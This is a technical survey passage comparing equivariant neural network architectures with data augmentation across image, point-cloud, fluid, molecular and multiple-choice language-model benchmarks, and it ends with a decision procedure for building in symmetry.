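The developer also has to know which poses the data already contain. To check this, Lawrence and colleagues propose applying a random transformation to half of the examples and training a small ordinary classifier to tell the two halves apart. If every pose is equally common, no classifier can beat 50% on new examples. If every image is upright and the group is the four quarter-turns, the best possible accuracy is 87.5%, because a quarter of the random turns are by 0°. For continuous rotations of upright images, the limit is 100%.

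If the result on the training set is near 50%, training already covers the group, so the test contains no unseen transformations. If the result on the test set is high, the ordinary test score is a poor measure of performance on rotated inputs, and the developer has to rotate the test examples. Lawrence and colleagues found strongly preferred orientations in ModelNet40 and in three molecular and materials datasets (QM9, revised MD17 and OC20).

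They also measure whether an object's orientation reveals its label. An untrained equivariant network reduces each object to an orientation, and a second network predicts the label from that orientation alone. If the second network does much better on the original data than on randomly rotated data, orientation carries useful information that an invariant model cannot use, so the invariant model may start with a lower score.

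### Digits on a sphere

Spherical MNIST consists of handwritten digits projected onto a sphere. Cohen and colleagues made one version with every digit in the same position and another with each digit turned by a random three-dimensional rotation. Their spherical network compares the image on the sphere with a filter in every orientation. An ordinary network of similar size received a flat projection.

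When trained on upright digits, the flat network had an accuracy of 0.98 on upright digits and 0.11 on rotated ones, which is about chance for ten digits. With the same training, the spherical network scored 0.96 and 0.94. The flat network reached only 0.23 on rotated digits even after training on them, which suggested that augmentation could not solve the problem.

*PDO-eS2CNNs* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) compared several later networks on the same task. HexRUNet-C has no built-in rotation symmetry. The icosahedral network is exactly equivariant to the 60 rotations that map an icosahedron (a solid with 20 triangular faces) onto itself. On a continuous sphere, PDO-eS2CNN would be equivariant to every rotation, but its grid introduces errors.

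| Network | Upright training, upright test | Upright training, rotated test | Rotated training, rotated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat network from 2018 | 98% | 11% | 23% |
| Spherical network from 2018 | 96% | 94% | 95% |
| HexRUNet-C | 99.45% | 29.84% | 97.05% |
| Icosahedral network | 99.43% | 69.99% | 99.31% |
| PDO-eS2CNN, larger version | 99.60% | 94.25% | 99.45% |

HexRUNet-C has about as many weights as the 2018 flat network, yet it reached 97% after training on rotated digits. The flat network's 23% therefore came from its design, not from a general failure of augmentation.

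The icosahedral network lost almost 30 points on arbitrary rotations when it wasn't trained on them. These rotations can be up to about 44° away from the nearest of the 60 rotations in its symmetry group. *Gauge Equivariant Convolutional Networks and the Icosahedral CNN* (2019) reports that the network generalizes perfectly to unseen rotations among those 60, and that its accuracy on arbitrary rotations exceeds 99% after training on them. *Coordinate Independent Convolutional Networks* (2021) calls the failure between the 60 rotations a mere overfitting effect because augmentation removes it without reducing accuracy, but the network's symmetry alone does not prevent it.

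*SO(3)-Equivariant Neural Networks for Learning from Scalar and Vector Fields on Spheres* (Ballerin, Blaser and Grong, 2025) repeated the test with an ordinary network more than 20 times larger than the flat one from 2018. It compared this network with a spherical network and a more general design with a wider choice of filters.

| Training digits | Test digits | Ordinary | Spherical | General spherical |
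|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | Upright | 99.47% | 96.81% | 98.23% |
| Upright | Any rotation | 16.20% | 97.38% | 97.97% |
| Rotated about one axis | Any rotation | 47.87% | 97.37% | 98.00% |
| Any rotation | Any rotation | 98.75% | 97.23% | 97.81% |

The larger ordinary network still fails on unseen rotations, and training on rotations about one axis only partly helps. After training on all rotations, the ordinary network beats both equivariant networks. But the equivariant networks do better when the digits are converted to vector fields, scoring 99.13% and 99.22% against 98.69% for the ordinary network.

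The spherical network's scores on upright and rotated digits differ by 57 images in 10,000. An exactly invariant network would classify each digit the same way in both tests, so this one is only approximately invariant, as expected when a network applies its activation functions on a grid.

Ballerin and colleagues also tested the networks on real weather data. The networks had to predict the next day's wind, estimate wind from temperature, or compress and restore a wind map. All rotations were about a single axis that doesn't pass through the poles. The table gives root-mean-square errors.

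| Task | Ordinary, original data | Ordinary, unseen rotations | Ordinary, trained on rotations | Spherical, original data | Spherical, unseen rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next day's wind | 1.66 | 2.27 | 1.60 | 1.72 | 1.70 |
| Wind from temperature | 1.82 | 3.33 | 1.48 | 2.02 | 2.01 |
| Compressing wind | 1.56 | 2.32 | 1.88 | 1.92 | 1.91 |

The spherical network's error was nearly flat, but an ordinary network trained on rotations had a lower error than the spherical one on rotated data in all three tasks. Because the rotations shared an axis, the ordinary network could still use location to some extent, which an equivariant network ignores. Training the ordinary network on up to ten years of data did not help it with unseen rotations. The symmetric networks also trained more slowly than the ordinary one, by a factor of about 193 for the spherical network and about 2,780 for the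 general network, although the general network needed far fewer passes through the data.

### Objects turned in any direction

ModelNet40 contains 12,311 3D models of objects in 40 classes, including 9,843 for training. In the usual protocol, objects in the narrow training set are rotated only about the vertical axis, so they can face any horizontal direction but always stand upright. The full test applies one random 3D rotation to each object.

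Deng, Litany and colleagues, who introduced Vector Neuron (VN) layers, ran this test on PointNet and DGCNN, both with and without VN layers. They also listed scores for other designs, including Tensor Field Networks, which are equivariant by construction, and RI-Framework, which uses invariant input features.

| Network | Vertical-axis training and test | Vertical-axis training, any rotation in test | Any rotation in both |
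|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 85.9% | 19.6% | 74.7% |
| VN-PointNet | 77.5% | 77.5% | 77.2% |
| DGCNN | 90.3% | 33.8% | 88.6% |
| VN-DGCNN | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.2% |
| Tensor Field Network | 88.5% | 85.3% | 87.6% |
| RI-Framework | 89.4% | 89.4% | 89.3% |

VN-PointNet keeps its accuracy at unseen rotations, but it scores 8.4 points below PointNet when all objects are upright, probably in part because PointNet can use their upright position. When training and test objects face any direction, PointNet can't do this and scores 2.5 points below VN-PointNet. VN-PointNet also has at most about two ninths as many weights as PointNet.

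The choice of base network affects the starting score more than the symmetry does. VN-DGCNN starts 0.8 points below DGCNN, a difference too small to interpret. By the theorem, an exactly invariant network learns nothing new from rotations added to the training data, yet VN-DGCNN's scores after the two kinds of training differ by 0.7 points, or about 17 test objects. A difference of that size probably comes from variation between training runs.

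The Tensor Field Network's score falls by 3.2 points, although its formula implies no drop. The cause could be preprocessing, numerical approximations or separate training runs, and identifying it would require auditing the pipeline.

Deng and colleagues found the same pattern when networks had to label the parts of an object, such as the legs and seat of a chair. They scored the overlap between predicted and true parts, where 100 is perfect. After training on rotations about the vertical axis, DGCNN scored 49.3 on arbitrary rotations and VN-DGCNN scored 81.4. Training on all rotations raised DGCNN to 78.6 and left VN-DGCNN at 81.4.

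A third task was to reconstruct a solid shape from 300 noisy surface points. An encoder summarizes the points, and a decoder predicts which locations lie inside the shape. After training on unrotated shapes, the ordinary system's overlap score was 71.4 on unrotated shapes and 30.9 on rotated ones. Replacing only the decoder with an invariant one gave 31.0 on rotated shapes, because the ordinary encoder had already broken the symmetry. Replacing both gave 69.3. The ordinary system scored 58.2 when trained on rotated shapes, but each training shape kept one fixed pose, so the augmentation was weaker than in the classification test.

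Newer methods also perform well in tests of this kind. Borgi and colleagues report that their 2026 network stays robust to unseen rotations when classifying point clouds. Lin and Levie report that adaptive canonicalization was more accurate on point clouds than augmentation, standard canonicalization or equivariant architectures. Their method searches for the best pose both during training and in use, so the ordinary network inside it doesn't need to learn the symmetry and can specialize in the poses it handles best.

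### Fluid flows under four transformations

Wang and colleagues tested networks that forecast convection, the motion of a fluid heated from below, by predicting velocities up to ten steps ahead. The test flows came from later times than the training flows. The team then made four transformed test sets by adding a constant velocity to the whole flow, multiplying all velocities by a random factor between 0 and 2, rotating the flow by quarter-turns, or rescaling space, time and velocity together.

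The comparison included ordinary networks trained on a data set enlarged to three times its original size with randomly transformed flows. The table gives root-mean-square errors for ResNet in three cases and for U-Net for quarter-turns.

| Test transformation | Ordinary | Trained on transformed flows | Equivariant | Equivariant, original flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added velocity | 2,940 | 1,100 | 710 | 710 |
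| Multiplied velocity | 4,300 | 1,540 | 670 | 690 |
| Quarter-turns | 2,780 | 860 | 740 | 680 |
| Rescaling | 1,960 | 1,010 | 850 | 700 |

On the original flows, all the networks had similar errors, so building in symmetry did not reduce accuracy here. The equivariant networks' error was the same with and without added velocity, a transformation for which their measured equivariance error was zero. Their error rose somewhat for quarter-turns and more for rescaling, for which they are only approximately equivariant. Rescaling also multiplies the velocities, which changes the size of the error, so the rescaling row does not directly test whether error stays constant across transformations.

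Even when both training and test flows were randomly transformed, the ordinary ResNet's error ranged from 920 to 1,500, depending on the transformation, while the equivariant versions' error ranged from 690 to 770. Wang and colleagues suggest that an ordinary network may lack the capacity to learn both the symmetry and the fluid's behavior.

Energy error measures how far a forecast is from having the right amount of energy in large and small swirls. Augmentation, which means training on transformed flows, sometimes increased this error. On flows with added velocity, it raised U-Net's error from 0.34 to 0.96, while the equivariant version had an error of 0.14. On rescaled flows, however, augmentation reduced the ordinary network's error from 4.25 to 1.47.

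The software transformed each recorded outcome together with its input, which imitates data from an unknown frame of reference. A fluid heated from the side behaves differently from one heated from below, because buoyancy still points upward, and the experiment does not show otherwise.

Wang and colleagues trained the networks on ocean currents from parts of the Atlantic, Indian and North Pacific oceans, then tested them on later dates and on a region of the South Pacific. All the equivariant networks had lower velocity errors than the ordinary ones. At later dates, the energy error was 0.83 for the ordinary ResNet, 0.94 for the ResNet trained on rotated copies and 0.43 for the rotation-equivariant ResNet.

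The theorem doesn't guarantee any of these gains, because no rotation turns the Atlantic into the South Pacific. They are evidence that symmetry can help with ordinary generalization, although the same researchers' later study of relaxed networks found no clear advantage on ocean currents.

### World models trained on a quarter of the circle

Wang's 2026 study is small, has a single author, and was run on a laptop. Besides the point-cloud experiment described above, it includes PushT, a simulated task in which a disk pushes a block toward a target position and angle. Training covered a 90° range of orientations. The table shows the error in the worst unseen range divided by the error in the training range. For the ordinary network, it gives the median, lowest and highest values from five training runs.

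| Test | Equivariant network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Block pushing, rotations in the plane | 1.00 | 12.7 (9.8 to 15.2) |
| Point clouds, rotations in space | 1.00 | 17.2 (8.1 to 23.2) |
| Point clouds, rotations and shifts | 1.00 | 24.8 (19 to 157) |

The ratio of 157 comes from one run with large shifts, not rotations. The equivariant network subtracts the center of each cloud, so it ignores shifts, while the ordinary network received the raw coordinates. Centering the ordinary network's input would have removed this failure without any equivariant layers.

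These ratios are also for an ordinary network trained without rotated copies. When Wang trained it on rotations from the whole group, the ratios fell to between 1.06 and 1.46. Augmentation therefore removed most of the variation in error across rotations, but not all of it.

In PushT, the ordinary network predicted the disk's movement at unseen orientations much better than the block's rotation. On a scale where 1 is the error from predicting no change, its error at those orientations rose from 0.002 to 0.09 for the disk's movement and from 0.77 to 2.33 for the block's angle. The disk's movement extrapolates well because it is nearly a linear function of the command. The equivariant network's error for the block's angle was 0.56 at every orientation, which is consistent but far from accurate.

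Wang also used 1,240 recorded movements of a real robot arm. The arm mostly pointed down, with a median deviation of 11°, so the training data covered a narrow range of orientations. The equivariant network had an error of 0.003 on both the original recordings and rotated ones. An ordinary network with 4.5 times as many weights had an error of 0.004 on the originals and, on average, about 11 times that on random rotations. The result confirms that the equivariant network handles real measurements correctly. It does not show that a real arm would move the same way when mounted sideways, because Wang rotated the recorded data and did not run the robot in new orientations.

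In the last test, the models controlled the block in 48 tasks, each repeated at unseen orientations. With a planner that shared the symmetry, the equivariant model missed the target angle by 7.28° on average at every orientation. The ordinary model's error was 3.68° larger at unseen orientations than at familiar ones. When Wang used a planner with a box-shaped limit on movements, the equivariant model's average error barely changed, but its error on individual tasks changed by up to 34°.

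### Shuffled answer options

Language models can be tested similarly by reordering the options in a multiple-choice question. The order should not affect which option is right, but it often affects the model's answer. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024) shuffled the answers in MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, while leaving the letters A to D in place. The experiment used two random shuffles because running all 24 orders of nearly 14,000 questions would have been impractical. The paper reports that shuffling can lower accuracy.

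*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) builds invariance to this reordering into existing language models. Removing the position encodings is not enough, because these models also use a *causal mask*, which lets each token draw only on earlier tokens. The last option can therefore draw on all the others while the first can draw on none, so the output can still depend on their order. Removing the mask as well would hide the order of the options, but also the order of the words within each option.

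Set-LLM therefore makes two changes to the prompt:

1. Every option starts at the same position number. If the question fills positions 0 to 5, each option starts at 6. The text after the options keeps the position numbers it would have in an ordinary prompt. Words keep their order within an option, but no option comes first.
2. Each token can draw on the whole prompt except the other options. Without this restriction, "Paris is great" and "London is awful" would look the same to the model as "Paris is awful" and "London is great", because the same words would occupy the same numbered positions.

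The options also have to appear without numbers or letters, since these impose an order. Egressy and Stühmer prove that the resulting model is exactly invariant to reordering the options. Rounding still interferes with this invariance, so they had to run the model at higher precision, which takes some extra computation.

They tested five models with 1 to 8 billion weights on four multiple-choice benchmarks and measured accuracy in two ways. *Random-order* accuracy is the average over the orders tested. *Adversarial-order* accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right in all of those orders. A model that always picks the first of two options has a random-order accuracy of 50% and an adversarial-order accuracy of zero. The two accuracies are equal for an exactly invariant model.

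Set-LLM matched or beat the ordinary models in random order and clearly beat them in adversarial order. The test covered every order except on CommonsenseQA, where it used only 24 of the 120 possible orders of the five options. An ordinary model's worst-case score on that dataset could therefore be lower than the one measured. This limitation doesn't apply to Set-LLM, because its invariance proof also covers the untested orders.

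The adapted models needed further training because the new numbering and mask differ from those they learned with. A developer who wants to keep the original model can instead run it on every order of the options and take the most common answer. This takes 24 runs for four options and 120 for five. Egressy and Stühmer break ties at random, so a tied question can still get a different answer if it is asked again.

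## Building the symmetry in or learning it from data

In several of the tests above, an ordinary network trained on transformations from the whole group came close to an equivariant one or beat it. Data augmentation is also simpler because it needs no special architecture. But the symmetry then depends on training, so a developer has to check how closely the trained network satisfies the exact symmetry equation and whether the remaining difference matters.

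### What augmentation over the whole group can achieve

If a task has a symmetry and every orientation is equally common in training, the best possible model is equivariant. Averaging any other model over the group removes the error caused by the spread in its predictions across orientations and leaves the rest of its error unchanged, as the earlier split of the mean squared error shows.

Training usually doesn't reach this best model. The loss penalizes asymmetry only at the training inputs, and a small spread across an input's copies adds so little to the loss that training does little to remove it. A few rotated copies are enough to make the small quadratic model exactly invariant, but a large network can give the same output for all copies of each training input and still give different outputs for copies of a new input. In Wang's world-model study, for instance, error still varied somewhat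 across rotations after augmentation.

A single network trained with augmentation isn't guaranteed to be exactly symmetric, but averaging the outputs of many networks brings the result closer to exact symmetry. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, cite proofs that ensembles trained with perfect augmentation become equivariant, even on inputs unlike the training data. Roughly, if the random starting weights favor no orientation, rotating an input has the same effect as drawing another equally likely set of weights, so the average over all draws is equivariant.

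*Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (2025) studies images in which each object changes size separately. It finds that augmentation helps but does not reliably produce equivariance, even when the training loss penalizes equivariance error.

### When training covers only some poses

People see some objects, such as toys, from every side, and others, such as heavy furniture, from only a few. Perin and Deny tested whether ordinary networks can learn rotation from objects seen at every angle and apply it to objects seen at only some. They rotated handwritten digits to eight angles and trained networks on every combination of digit and angle except one digit in its upright position.

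A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did well on new images of the combinations included in training. They did much worse on the combination left out, and training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help. Accuracy improved when the angles were closer together.

To explain this, Perin and Deny use the fact that very wide networks behave like kernel regression, which predicts a label from the labels of similar training inputs. Suppose two classes, labeled +1 and −1, have N poses each. The poses alternate around a circle, and the similarity of two inputs depends only on the number of steps between them. The table K of all similarities then has one eigenvalue λ for each wave frequency around the circle. If one pose is missing from training, the error there is

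error = (1/λ_N) / (average of 1/λ over all frequencies),

where λ_N belongs to the fastest wave. The derivation has three steps:

1. In kernel regression, the error at a left-out input i is (K⁻¹y)ᵢ / (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ, where y is the list of labels.
2. The labels alternate between +1 and −1, so y is itself the fastest wave, and K⁻¹y = y/λ_N.
3. Every diagonal entry of K⁻¹ equals the average of 1/λ. Dividing gives the formula, up to the sign of the label.

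With two poses per class, we can calculate the prediction for a missing pose whose correct label is +1. Identical inputs have a similarity of 1. An error above 1 means the prediction has the wrong sign.

| Similarity of the two poses in a class | Similarity to neighbors in the other class | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | −1.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.54 |

In the first row, the eigenvalues are 2.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. Their inverses average 1.99, so the error is 5/1.99 = 2.51 and the prediction is 1 − 2.51 = −1.51. The model misclassifies the missing pose because it resembles the other class more than its own. Separating the classes makes the prediction barely correct. Making the poses within a class more alike, for example by using closer angles, makes it clearly correct.

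The model succeeds in the last row because the missing pose resembles a known one, not because it has learned what a rotation is. Perin and Deny conclude that ordinary networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that their architecture lacks. Their theory assumes infinitely wide networks and needs further approximations for real digits, but its predictions matched most of their experiments with networks of normal size.

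A network can extrapolate better if it learns the transformation as a separate operation. Dinh and Deny trained an encoder that turns an image into 70 numbers, and a *latent operator*, a matrix that changes those numbers the way rotating or shifting the image by one step would. Applying the matrix repeatedly reaches poses absent from training. To classify an image, the program tries every possible pose, undoes it with the operator, and keeps the version closest to any of 2,000 reference examples.

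The training poses were rotations of up to 72° and shifts of up to 4 pixels in either direction. A *fixed* operator has the right cycle length built in, while a *learned* one starts as a random matrix. The table gives the range of accuracies over the poses in each group.

| Model | Rotations, seen | Rotations, unseen | Horizontal shifts, seen | Horizontal shifts, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No operator | 74–79% | 25–32% | 88–89% | 28–80% |
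| Fixed operator | 87% | 86–87% | 94% | 90–94% |
| Learned operator | 85–89% | 86–87% | 92–94% | 72–93% |

When the program received the true angle, both operators reached about 95% to 96% accuracy at every rotation, so most of the remaining rotation errors came from choosing the wrong pose. The learned operator also became less accurate far from the training range, scoring only 84% at a horizontal shift of 14 pixels even with the true shift. Dinh and Deny have no theory of how far such an operator stays accurate, and nobody has shown that the approach extrapolates on large, complex data sets.

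### How well molecular models learn rotation

Rotation symmetry is certain for an isolated molecule, and equivariant networks have long been common in molecular modeling. But in 2024, Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3, a prominent program for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules, without the equivariant design of its predecessor. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues write in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024) that AlphaFold 3's developers found no benefit in equivariant architectures and used data augmentation instead. Eissler and colleagues report that the developers gave engineering complexity as the reason for the change.

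Later studies measured how much symmetry such networks learn. Shen and colleagues followed three networks through training and calculated the share of each network's squared error that came from broken rotation symmetry. That share fell to 2% or less in all three within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps.

| Network and task | Share early in training | Share later |
|---|---|---|
| EScAIP, predicting forces on atoms | 0.1% | 0.3% |
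| VoxMol, removing noise from 3D grids of molecules | About 2% | 5–10% |
| Proteína, generating protein backbones | 2% or less | Up to 6%, depending on the noise level |

The share rises again because the spread levels off while the rest of the error keeps falling. Shen and colleagues attribute the fast start to the shape of the loss. Gradient descent is slow when the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. The ratio of the sharpest to the gentlest curvature was about 1,000 times smaller for EScAIP's symmetry error than for its main task, 100 times smaller for Proteína and 10 times smaller for VoxMol.

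Two of these networks had less to learn than their results suggest. EScAIP's inner features are rotation-invariant by design, and only its last layer can break the symmetry. VoxMol had to learn only 90° rotations, which map its grid onto itself. Training set size also mattered, because EScAIP's symmetry error eventually began to grow again when the network had only 500 or 5,000 training examples.

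Eissler and colleagues' MD-ET is a transformer that predicts forces without built-in rotation symmetry. They trained it on about 30 million molecular structures, with two randomly rotated and mirrored copies of each. Its average force error was 29.9 millielectronvolts per ångström (meV/Å), compared with 32.1 for SpookyNet and 42.5 for PaiNN, which are both equivariant. SpookyNet's training data included other arrangements of the test molecules, which should have made its test easier.

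MD-ET's equivariance error on test molecules was 0.06 kcal/mol/Å, or about 2.6 meV/Å, which is small compared with typical forces. The error was larger on molecules unlike those in training. Some of the error came from rounding. In one test, switching from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic reduced the variation in force size across orientations more than tenfold for the larger molecules, but forces were still slightly larger in one half of the orientations than in the other.

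That bias mattered in simulations of isolated molecules, which should conserve energy. Eissler and colleagues simulated the eight chain-shaped alkanes from methane to octane. In 32-bit arithmetic, energy tended to build up in the larger ones until the simulation broke down. In 64-bit arithmetic, six of the eight were stable. All eight became stable when the program also rotated the molecule randomly before each force calculation and rotated the forces back afterward.

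Random rotation stops the bias from always acting in the same direction. For example, an error of one millionth per step adds up to 1 over a million steps if its sign never changes, but typically to only 0.001 if its sign is random.

Even with both remedies, simulations of many other molecules failed. Broken rotation symmetry is not the only possible cause, because MD-ET also lacks built-in energy conservation, and forces that rotate perfectly with the molecule can still fail to conserve energy. When a simulated thermostat held the temperature steady, the measured properties hardly differed from those of models with the physics built in.

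Domina and colleagues found larger symmetry errors in PET, another transformer trained on random rotations. The median ratio of equivariance error to total error was 10% for energy, 31% for forces and 26% for stress. These ratios look much worse than Shen and colleagues' numbers partly because they are calculated from unsquared errors. A ratio of 31% corresponds to roughly 10% of the squared error, and a ratio of 10% to 1%.

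PET also had trouble with quantities that transform in less familiar ways. One was a number that changes sign when a molecule is mirrored. PET made no progress on it for about 120 passes through the data, then learned it quickly. Another was a component of the electron density with a complicated dependence on angle. After 2,000 passes, PET had learned only to predict zero. Its equivariance error still fell, because predicting zero is perfectly equivariant.

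Domina and colleagues solved the second problem by giving PET more detailed information about the directions between atoms. Angular features of order 4 or 8 were enough, but those of order 2 were not. The rest of the network stayed unconstrained.

### Whether the advantage lasts at scale

Many researchers expect built-in structure to matter less as data and computing power grow. Brehmer and colleagues tested this on simulated collisions among three to ten solid objects. They compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one of similar design, and gave both models the direction of gravity as an input that rotates with the scene.

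The equivariant transformer needed fewer training examples than the ordinary one, but data augmentation closed this gap when the ordinary transformer made enough passes through the data. When data were plentiful and computation was the limit, the equivariant transformer had a lower error at every compute budget over a thousandfold range, and its advantage remained a similar factor throughout.

These budgets count arithmetic operations, not training time. Brehmer and colleagues note that two models with the same count could differ by a factor of ten in training time, partly because the equivariant code used the processors less efficiently.

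Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of building the symmetry in grows with computation. They trained networks on up to 34 million molecules and fitted the error to F/C^γ, where C is the amount of computation and F and γ are constants for each architecture. A larger γ means that extra computation reduces the error by a larger factor. The last two columns show how much of the original error remains.

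| Architecture | Exponent γ | After 10 times the computation | After 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message-passing network | 0.142 | 72% | 52% |
| EGNN, equivariant with vector features | 0.173 | 67% | 45% |
| GemNet-OC, based on distances and angles | 0.255 | 56% | 31% |
| eSEN, equivariant with more detailed angular features | 0.403 | 40% | 16% |

When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training in hours on identical processors, the exponents still rose from the ordinary network to the high-order one. Augmentation did not change the ordinary network's exponent. When they reused 1% of the data for 100 passes, the network overfitted without augmentation, but with it the exponent returned to about 0.14. A penalty for broken symmetry, calculated on five rotated copies of each molecule, also left the exponent unchanged and made training take about six times as much computation.

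The studies compare different things, which is why they seem to conflict. Shen and colleagues measured how much error would disappear if a trained network became perfectly symmetric. An equivariant architecture can also predict better for other reasons, so the gap between architectures can be much larger than 2% even if imperfect symmetry accounts for 2% of the trained network's error.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh report exponents of 0.173 for EGNN and 0.403 for eSEN. Both models are equivariant by construction, so exact symmetry cannot explain the difference. More detailed angular features probably contribute, because raising their highest order from 2 to 4 in eSEN improved the exponent.

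The results also depend on which networks were compared. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a basic message-passing network as their ordinary network because standard transformers were unstable in their tests, while MD-ET and PET are carefully designed transformers. The equivariant networks compared with MD-ET did not include eSEN. Either approach may therefore have done better partly because the alternative was weak. All the networks in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's study also fit on a single processor with 40 gigabytes of memory, so the trends may not continue at industrial scale.

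### When a guarantee is worth its cost

Shen and colleagues suggest weighing the loss penalty from imperfect symmetry against the *efficiency gap*, the extra time and difficulty of training an equivariant model. They report that networks with built-in 3D rotation equivariance can be 10 to 100 times slower than ordinary ones. If imperfect symmetry accounts for only 2% of an ordinary network's squared error, that network may reach a lower error in the same training time. The rule is sensible when only average test error matters, but it is less useful in four situations.

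**The test conditions are unknown.** Learned symmetry is weakest on unfamiliar inputs, as MD-ET's errors show. *Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) compares two versions of a program that learns to sample from probability distributions. The scale-equivariant version did better outside the family of distributions it trained on, but worse within it. The paper suggests that the other version learned facts about scale that were useful only within that family.

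**A small average error from broken symmetry can include a few large errors.** Suppose the mean squared error is 1 and broken symmetry contributes 0.02 of it. If that contribution comes entirely from one input in 1,000, the squared symmetry error on those inputs averages 20. The root-mean-square symmetry error on them is then about 4.5, compared with an overall root-mean-square error of 1.

When a model runs for a long time on its own output, a bias too small to notice in one step can accumulate, as it did in MD-ET's simulations.

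If an application requires proof that a model is invariant, building the symmetry in can provide it. Testing a learned symmetry can't, because random tests can miss rare failures. Even showing with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than one in a million takes about 3 million random trials without a failure.

If none of these applies and the inputs in use will have the same orientations as the training data, an ordinary model may be the better choice, especially since breaking a symmetry can improve accuracy on familiar orientations.

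### A decision procedure

The same questions apply to other known structure, such as a conservation law or the fact that a list has no meaningful order.

1. **Is the structure certain?** If it comes from physics or from the definition of the task, consider building it in. If it holds only roughly, use a relaxed network or augmentation. Wang, Walters and Yu (2022), in *Data Augmentation vs. Equivariant Networks*, prove a lower upper bound on forecasting error for equivariant networks than for augmentation, and find that approximately equivariant networks can do better than both when the symmetry is imperfect. They warn that these bounds may be far above the actual errors.
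2. **Does it act exactly on the recorded data?** Reordering a list does, but turning a photographed object in depth does not. If the action is inexact, change the sensor or the representation, or treat the symmetry as something to learn.
3. **Can every stage respect it?** Include preprocessing, sampling, the planner and the final decision. If one stage has to break the structure, an exact network in the middle may still improve accuracy, but the developer can't claim an exact guarantee for the whole system.
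4. **What does it cost?** Compare training time, running time and accuracy at the same budget, using the best ordinary model available and full augmentation. Then decide whether the guarantee justifies any extra cost.

The extra computation needed to build in a structure varies greatly from one structure to another. Making a transformer ignore the order of a set mainly means leaving out its position encodings, so Shen and colleagues consider the overhead minimal, and building in this symmetry is the norm. Invariant outputs such as a molecule's energy also add little computation, because they can be predicted from distances, which are quick to compute. Exact invariance to fractional image shifts makes ConvNeXt take about five times as long to train. Energy conservation falls in between. Eissler and colleagues estimate that calculating forces from the slope of a predicted energy takes two to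 three times as long as predicting them directly.

If the symmetry is unknown, a program can search for it. Santos-Escriche and colleagues' LieAugmenter adjusts a set of continuous transformations while it trains an ordinary prediction network. Transformations that change the right answers raise the loss, so training moves away from them. The resulting network is only approximately equivariant. The search also cannot find mirror reflections, because it builds each transformation gradually, starting from no change.

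### Combining the two approaches

**Averaging at test time.** A developer can apply the group averaging described earlier to an ordinary model after training. With N independent random rotations, the expected squared error is the error of the full average plus the spread across rotations divided by N. If the spread makes up 2% of the original error, averaging over five rotations reduces it to 0.4% of that error, which lowers the total by 1.6%. More rotations can lower it by at most another 0.4%. This fits Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's finding that the benefit of averaging levels off quickly and leaves the scaling exponent unchanged.

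**Adjusting the last layer.** Domina and colleagues recalculate only the final linear layer of a trained network, adding a penalty for equivariance error. The calculation has a direct solution and needs one pass through the training set, with each structure in many orientations. For PET's stress predictions, it halved the equivariance error and raised the prediction error by less than 1%. For the other outputs the gain was mostly modest, because augmentation had already removed most of the equivariance error.

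**Relaxing the constraint late.** A developer can train an equivariant network first and then relax the symmetry constraint on its weights in a final training stage. This suits data whose symmetry is slightly imperfect. The exact guarantee no longer holds once the constraint is relaxed, so the developer has to measure the equivariance error again.

Loosening the symmetry constraint during training and restoring it afterwards can make training easier and still produce an exactly equivariant model. Shen and colleagues cite several studies in which loosening exact equivariance improved learning, and their analysis of EScAIP shows how a developer could restore the symmetry in that model. Its last layer uses three sets of weights, one for each coordinate axis, and is equivariant when all three are equal. Replacing each set with their average would therefore make the force predictions exactly equivariant,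 up to rounding. The symmetry error grows roughly with the square of the differences between the sets, so if training has made them nearly equal, the replacement should change the predictions very little.
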